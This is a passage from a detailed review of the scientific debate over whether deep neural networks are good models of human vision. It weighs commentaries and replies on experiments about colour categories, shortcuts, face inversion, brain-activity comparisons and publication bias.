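They also argued that ImageNet supplies too little information to constrain a large network tightly. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the labels on a million images carry about 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte. Many different networks can fit those labels, including ones that use shortcuts. Training a network to choose physical actions or predict the next frames of a video would constrain it far more. Studies with simulated agents had given promising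 first results, but it was still a hypothesis that such training would make existing DNNs see like people.

Summerfield and Thompson also wanted more natural tasks, and added an anatomical reason. Information leaves the early visual cortex by two routes, a ventral one that deals with what an object is and a dorsal one that deals with where it is and how to act on it. Damage at the back of the brain, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, can leave patients unable to recognise an object by putting its parts together, or to count several objects at once. DNNs struggle with much the same tasks. Perhaps a network trained only to name objects resembles a ventral stream working alone, and modellers should build the dorsal stream as well. Usefully, this proposal predicts which failures should then disappear.

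German and Jacobs proposed using generative models instead of discriminative ones. Most DNNs in the dispute are discriminative, which means that they learn only to tell categories apart. A generative model learns to produce new examples of a category, and it cannot produce a convincing chair without representing the overall shape of one. They also wanted to limit the model's capacity, because people remember only part of what they see. Their example was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction loses detail, and the losses can resemble human ones. For instance, people tend to fill in features they have forgotten with common values, as a mathematical model of limited memory predicts. German and Jacobs acknowledged that such models need a lot of computing power and that nobody has an objective way to judge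 the examples they produce. The authors added that research on how these models might represent parts and relations still requires simple images. Requiring models of vision to recognise photographs would therefore rule out one of the more promising approaches for now.

The authors supported all these lines of work but doubted that better training alone would be enough. They thought that representing relations between parts might require a major change in architecture.

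Gur thought that DNNs could not be repaired. He listed anatomical differences from the brain, for example that DNNs can have more than 20 layers while the visual hierarchy has four areas, and then argued that no computational system could match human perception. People can recognise a turtle from a cluster of small dots, about 0.6 degrees wide, shown for about 50 milliseconds. Only cells in V1 have receptive fields small enough to register the dots, and Gur held that 50 milliseconds is too short for the signal to pass through the later areas. He also argued that a computer produces only a label, whereas people see the whole object and its details together.

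The timing argument is weak, because the brain can keep working after the dots vanish. The authors themselves put object identification at about 150 milliseconds. The other argument does not account for the network's earlier layers, which can retain detail that the final label leaves out. The anatomical differences Gur describes are real, but every model omits something, and he would need to show that these omissions cause the failures.

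### Have newer models become more human-like?

Wichmann and colleagues were the most optimistic that DNNs would improve with time. They wrote that "With DNNs, today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". DNNs used to fail on distorted images, but some now matched or outperformed people on many kinds of distortion. Their errors had become somewhat more like human errors. They had also relied on texture, but by 2023 some relied on shape about as much as people do. Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence to rule out future DNNs overcoming at least some of the remaining limits.

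The forecast is hard to fault in that cautious form, and their own examples had already confirmed it. It is much less clear whether newer networks are becoming more human-like in general. Linsley, Feng and Serre's 2025 finding that agreement with primate vision has levelled off or fallen counts against that idea, as do Biscione and colleagues' MindSet results, in which every network struggled on many of the experiments.

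Systems that answer questions about pictures in words have also had trouble. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) combined clinical tests of vision with 22 tests from MindSet, covering abilities such as judging length, completing partly hidden shapes and recognising altered drawings. The models tested date from April 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well do better.

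None of this shows whether the forecast is right. MindSet comes largely from critics of DNNs, who chose findings they thought a model of human vision ought to explain, and a single round of tests cannot show a trend. A fair check would run the same controlled experiments on successive generations of models. Wichmann and colleagues did not expect engineering alone to close the gap between DNNs and human vision. They called for DNN research that draws on vision science, so networks that became more accurate without becoming more human-like would not prove them wrong.

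### The argument resumes online

In 2026 the dispute over natural images resumed in the comments on a blog post whose author wanted cognitive scientists to ground their models in the range of natural tasks that people perform. One critic, Jeffrey Bowers, quoted the authors' reply to the commentaries at length. He is identifiable because he referred to a 2025 paper on language acquisition as his own, and the University of Bristol lists it among Bowers's publications.

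Bowers argued that people arrive at the laboratory after a lifetime of seeing natural scenes, so an artificial figure tests the solution that this experience has produced, and a model that responds differently has found another solution. The blogger replied that a narrow task has too many solutions. Someone could hand-build a model that judges whether two shapes from a small set are the same, and learn little about how people do it for all shapes. Bowers saw the same problem with natural images, since networks can label photographs by texture. Each is right that a model can succeed on the other's preferred evidence without working as human vision does. Bowers also said that he did not expect one model to explain everything, and praised DNNs that had reproduced a range of experimental results on how people recognise printed words.

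The blog's author also gave an example of what an image-computable model can do that JIM cannot. Researchers had reported conflicting results on whether the perirhinal cortex, best known for its role in memory, also contributes to perception. Tyler Bonnen, who had signed DiCarlo and colleagues' commentary, and his co-workers used a DNN as a model of the ventral stream without that region and gave it the images from earlier experiments. If the model can do a task, people should be able to do it without the perirhinal cortex, and experiments that seemed to conflict may have used tasks of different difficulty.

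Bowers rejected the conclusion because he did not accept that DNNs approximate the ventral stream, citing the failures of vision-language models on most of the MindSet experiments. That is a serious objection, but this use of a DNN does not require a full model of human vision. The same tasks have to be hard for the network as for the ventral stream alone, and researchers can test that separately from whether the network shows the Müller-Lyer illusion.

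## Experiments that the two sides read differently

Several commentators complained that Bowers and colleagues had passed over experiments in which DNNs did well. The authors looked up some of these experiments and replied that the commentators had overstated the results. The experiments on colour, brain activity, shortcuts and faces came from the commentators' own laboratories.

### Colour categories

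Hue changes smoothly around the colour circle, but people divide it into categories such as green and blue. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that had learned to recognise objects would do the same. They took a network trained on ImageNet, replaced only its final layer, and trained the new layer to sort pictures of coloured words into a few narrow bands of hue. They then tested it on every hue in between. If the network had no colour categories, the borders between neighbouring answers should move whenever the training bands moved. Most of the borders stayed roughly where they were, and there were about seven of them. Ten people did a similar matching task, and their borders largely agreed with the network's.

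The evidence linking colour categories to object learning depends on a control experiment. The team trained the same kind of network on the same photographs, but to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. In their commentary, de Vries and three co-authors wrote that human-like categories appeared only in the object-trained network, so learning about objects "may be crucial". Bowers and his colleagues replied that, according to an appendix to the colour paper, an untrained network also showed some categorical perception. They thought this substantially weakened the claim.

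The paper supports a position between the two. De Vries and colleagues had already acknowledged that the scene-trained network showed some "categorical traits", although its borders did not divide the spectrum as people do. So a network can have some kind of colour categories without object training, and the untrained network is further evidence of this. The narrower claim, that object training puts the borders in human-like places, still holds unless the untrained network's borders fall there too. De Vries and colleagues also found that the mix of colours in ImageNet might explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because the scene-trained network saw the same photographs. In their abstract, they conclude only that basic visual skills "can contribute" to colour categories, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

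The authors accepted a separate criticism, that the brain mixes colour and shape more than they had written. They did not discuss the commentary's other examples, including one in which networks and people behaved similarly when experimenters manipulated the cues that help people see a constant colour under changing light.

### Brain activity fed into a network

Love and Mok offered a study by Sexton and Love (2022) as an answer to the complaint that RSA and similar methods only measure correlations. The procedure was roughly this:

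1. Record the activity that an image produces in a region of the brain.
2. Convert it, with a linear transform, into the format of one layer of a DNN.
3. Put the result in place of that layer's own response to the image, and let the later layers finish the job.
4. Check whether the network names the object correctly.

When Sexton and Love replaced a network's own activity with brain activity, the network still identified objects more accurately than chance. They took this as evidence that the brain and the network represent objects in similar ways. In their reply, Bowers et al. pointed out that the replacement cut accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 10 in one experiment, and from about 58 per cent to under 2 in another.

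The authors' reply does not give the chance level, which depends on how many labels the network can choose from. A standard ImageNet network has 1,000 labels, so a guess would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. An accuracy just under 2 per cent would then be nearly twenty times chance, though the margin would be smaller with fewer labels. Brain activity therefore carried some information that the network could use, but the network still lost most of its ability. The drop alone does not show that the representations differ, because brain recordings are noisy and a linear transform also loses information.

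The authors' other, more serious objection is that brain activity fed into a network can produce the right answer even when the two systems use different features. Suppose that a brain region responds to the shape of a cat and a network layer responds to fur. Cats in photographs usually have both, so a transform fitted to such photographs can turn the region's response to shape into the layer's response to fur, and the network will classify the image as a cat. Pictures in which shape and texture conflict would be a better test.

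Love and Mok gave another example, which the authors did not address. Roads and Love (2021) used human judgements to map the similarities among 50,000 images. Every deep-learning model they compared with this map diverged from it, and the models that were better by engineering standards diverged more. Although this large prediction study lacked the manipulations that the authors recommend, it exposed a fault in the models. It did not identify the features responsible, and the authors' main complaint about such studies is that they fail to do so.

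### Filtering out shortcuts

The target article used the pixel experiments of Malhotra, Evans and Bowers to show how readily DNNs take shortcuts. Love and Mok replied that Dagaev and colleagues (2023) had already dealt with this problem. Dagaev and colleagues assume that a solution is probably a shortcut if a very simple network can find it. They first train a small network. If it can classify an image, that image may contain a shortcut, so they give it less weight when they train the full-sized network. The large network then learns mostly from images that the small one classified poorly.

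The authors argued that this method would fail if the shortcut were widespread. In the pixel experiments, the telltale pixel was present in 80 to 100 per cent of the images. The objection is convincing at 100 per cent, because the small network can classify every image by its pixel, so every image loses weight and the large network has none left from which to learn anything else. It is less clear that the objection holds at 80 per cent, because about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the dataset used, would be without the telltale pixel. A network could learn a good deal about objects from those, and the authors cited no experiment in which the method failed at that level.

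They also doubted that a small network would find every shortcut, because a large network might rely on a combination of features that people ignore and that a small network cannot detect. People use simple cues themselves, so a model of human vision should prefer the features that people prefer, even when those features are easy to learn. Dagaev and colleagues' method may therefore make a network more reliable without making it more human-like.

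### Upside-down faces

Turning a picture upside down makes most objects harder to recognise, and the effect is much larger for faces. Yovel and Abudarham wrote that DNNs show this face inversion effect too, whereas older hand-built models do not, because the simple features they extract are similar either way up.

The authors replied by citing Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham's own paper. In that study, networks that had learned equal numbers of faces and of items from another category, such as birds of a single species, were about equally impaired when either was upside down. The effect therefore came from expertise and was not specific to faces. In most studies of people, however, experts in another category still show a larger inversion effect for faces. Yovel and her co-authors' explanation was that even a keen birdwatcher has far more experience with faces than with birds. The authors agreed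 that, if future work supports this, it will be a good example of a DNN explaining important psychological data.

Here the original study supports the authors' description, because the commentary left out the condition about equal training. But the study also illustrates what Yovel and Abudarham value in DNNs. An experimenter can easily train a network on as many birds as faces, but nobody can raise a child that way. Networks have not settled the question. Yovel and Abudarham also cited a study by Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) that used networks to address it. Its title, *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, gives the opposite answer.

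### Outlines and abstract relations

Some commentators supplied new evidence against DNNs. Kellman and colleagues described a case in which RSA and a direct test seemed to disagree. Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne (2018) had used RSA to compare a network's responses to photographs and line drawings. They concluded that training on photographs gives a network abstract representations like those that let people recognise drawings. Kellman's group had tested whether two networks, VGG-19 and AlexNet, could name objects from their outlines. Neither network's top-ranked answer was ever correct, and for 78 per cent of the objects the networks did worse than random guessing among the ImageNet categories.

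Kellman and colleagues suspected that a confound had produced the high RSA scores. That is plausible, but the results do not strictly contradict each other. A network's inner layers might respond similarly to a photograph and a drawing even if its final layer, which has learned only from photographs, mislabels the drawing. A line drawing can also include details inside the object that a bare outline lacks. A high RSA score doesn't guarantee that a network can use the information.

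Other results from the same laboratory suggest that networks make little use of overall shape. Networks classified about 40 per cent of silhouettes correctly, but small serrations along the edge reduced their accuracy to chance or below, while people were unaffected. Networks also misclassified glass figurines, labelling a robin a shower cap and a polar bear a can opener.

The group's experiments on abstract relations, in which networks dropped to chance on new displays, also tested whether networks could judge if two shapes are the same and which of two polygons has more sides. The networks had already learned to classify objects, and the result was the same whether the team retrained part or all of each one. Kellman and colleagues wrote that they had often seen a network do fairly well at such a task, then found that it was using some obscure property that happened to correlate with the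 relation. This supports the authors' case for controlled experiments, but it is weaker evidence that networks can never learn relations, because all the networks tested had first been trained to classify objects.

### Brain matches with better data

The target article cited an RSA study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who used better brain data and found that networks matched only the early visual areas, and only for familiar objects. In their commentary, they suggested that this was because engineers had modelled the networks on those areas and trained them on photographs of real objects.

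That finding rests on RSA scores, which need as much caution when they are low as when they are high. Two of the laboratory's other findings come from deliberate changes to the images. The first concerns tolerance, the ability to represent an object consistently when something other than its identity changes. In people, the pattern of similarities among objects becomes more stable under such changes from lower to higher visual areas. The pattern did not become more stable in DNNs, whatever their architecture or depth, even after training that emphasised shape. The second finding is that the response to a pair of objects in higher visual areas is close to the average of the responses to each object alone, which was not true of the networks.

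Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam drew a stronger conclusion than the authors did. They wanted more resources for basic research on vision, with DNNs as a tool for jobs such as choosing stimuli. They argued that researchers would have to understand the brain thoroughly before they could make networks more like it, and by then might not need the networks. But a partial understanding of the brain can suggest a change to a network, and testing the changed network can improve that understanding.

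### Successes the authors accept

The authors named two results as good examples of DNNs accounting for controlled experiments. The first came from Anderson, Storrs and Fleming. People misjudge how glossy a surface is because its shape and lighting change the pattern of its highlights. A network trained on the correct answers did not predict people's judgements, but networks that learned without labels, by summarising and predicting their input, got the same surfaces right and wrong as people did.

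The shared mistakes are strong evidence because any accurate model will agree with people where people are right, but few models would be expected to make the same mistakes. The comparison between the two kinds of training also suggests that the mistakes come from how people learn. People never receive a list of correct gloss values, so their visual systems may have learned to separate gloss from shape and lighting in a similar, imperfect way. The authors accepted the result and its possible implication for human learning.

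The second example is an experiment by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), which tested whether networks are sensitive to the features that Biederman thought people use to recognise objects, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. The networks were sensitive to many of them. The target article had classed this as a prediction-based experiment. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, objected that it had tested a specific hypothesis and had varied shape and category independently. In their response, Bowers and colleagues conceded the point by calling the work controlled. They added that the finding had surprised them and that they had since replicated it in unpublished work. The results of Biscione and colleagues' later MindSet tests are consistent with the finding.

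The authors called such successes "the exception, not the rule". Op de Beeck and Bracci thought that such research had been common from the start, and listed several more studies that tested mechanisms. Neither side did a count, and a fair one would have to include every controlled experiment on DNNs. The misclassified study suggests that the target article's selection of studies was not entirely reliable.

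### Language models

The commentaries on language raised similar issues. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues reported that ChatGPT identified only one meaning of "the chicken is ready to eat", in which the chicken is the food. Houghton and colleagues cited evidence that a language model and people made similar numbers of grammatical errors but in different sentences. The authors criticised a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, whose models predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. In three of the four datasets, the explainable variance was only 4 to 10 per cent of the total variance. The claims about what language models cannot do date from 2023 and may not hold for current models.

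### Marketing, falsification and peer review

The authors thought these disagreements reflected a wider habit of publicising similarities and playing down differences. Tarr (2023), in *My pet pig won't fly and I want a refund*, replied with a story about a retired man in Florida who buys a pig because advertisements showed pigs flying and playing poker. When he complains, the salesman says that this was just marketing and that pigs are remarkable animals anyway. Tarr considered the quotations at the start of the target article to be similar marketing, and doubted that many researchers were really confused. He regarded DNNs as "proxy models", useful for studying the assumptions and constraints in a complex system, and wanted less worrying about what they can't do.

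The authors replied that DiCarlo and colleagues and Golan and colleagues had both just repeated the claim that DNNs are the best models, apparently in earnest. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that nobody makes that claim seriously. Wichmann and colleagues agreed that some of the quotations were exaggerated, but blamed their writers and a scientific culture that rewards boldness rather than the networks.

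The authors also charged that reviewers and editors resist papers that only show a DNN failing. They reported that reviewers and editors often demand a "solution", meaning a model that does behave like people, and Bowers had collected examples for a 2022 workshop talk. They compared this to psychology's bias against publishing null results, which led to many false conclusions. Golan and colleagues saw no such resistance and thought the article's long list of published failures "rather impressively illustrates the opposite".

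Neither argument settles the matter. A list of published failures doesn't show how many others reviewers rejected, and a collection of rejections is hard to interpret without knowing how often papers about similarities are rejected too. Comparing how reviewers treat papers of similar quality that reach opposite conclusions would be more informative.

Mayo (2026), the philosopher whose idea of severe testing the authors had adopted, wrote about their work that January in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. She agreed that researchers had not properly tested the supposed similarities between networks and people, and proposed using "falsifying results" for what reviewers call "negative results". A null result in statistics usually just fails to find an effect, whereas an experiment in which a network is insensitive to the relations between parts counts directly against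 the claim that it sees as people do.

Mayo wondered whether the field was changing, and Bowers replied in the comments that there had been some progress, but "not much". He welcomed Brain-Score's competition for tests that models fail, but said that NeurIPS had rejected the MindSet paper twice and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, once. He also described an attempt to publish a criticism of Centaur, a model that had predicted human behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 psychology experiments. Bowers and colleagues found that it could often recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. *Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined the criticism. According to Bowers, the editor wrote that Centaur's creators had acknowledged it was not a theory and that nobody should expect it to work in extreme situations. Bowers did not think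 it was extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a human-like memory limit.

These examples are more specific than the original charge, but they all come from one researcher's account of his own papers, and the big machine-learning conferences reject most submissions. One reviewer did raise a question for the authors, complaining that even after running MindSet's experiments, it "remains unclear what we should do" to improve the models. "Deep problems with neural network models of human vision" had promised that controlled experiments would show modellers what to fix better than benchmark scores do. The reviewer may have been asking for a solution before accepting evidence of a problem, as Bowers believes, but a modeller who learns that a network does not reproduce the Müller-Lyer illusion still has to work out why.
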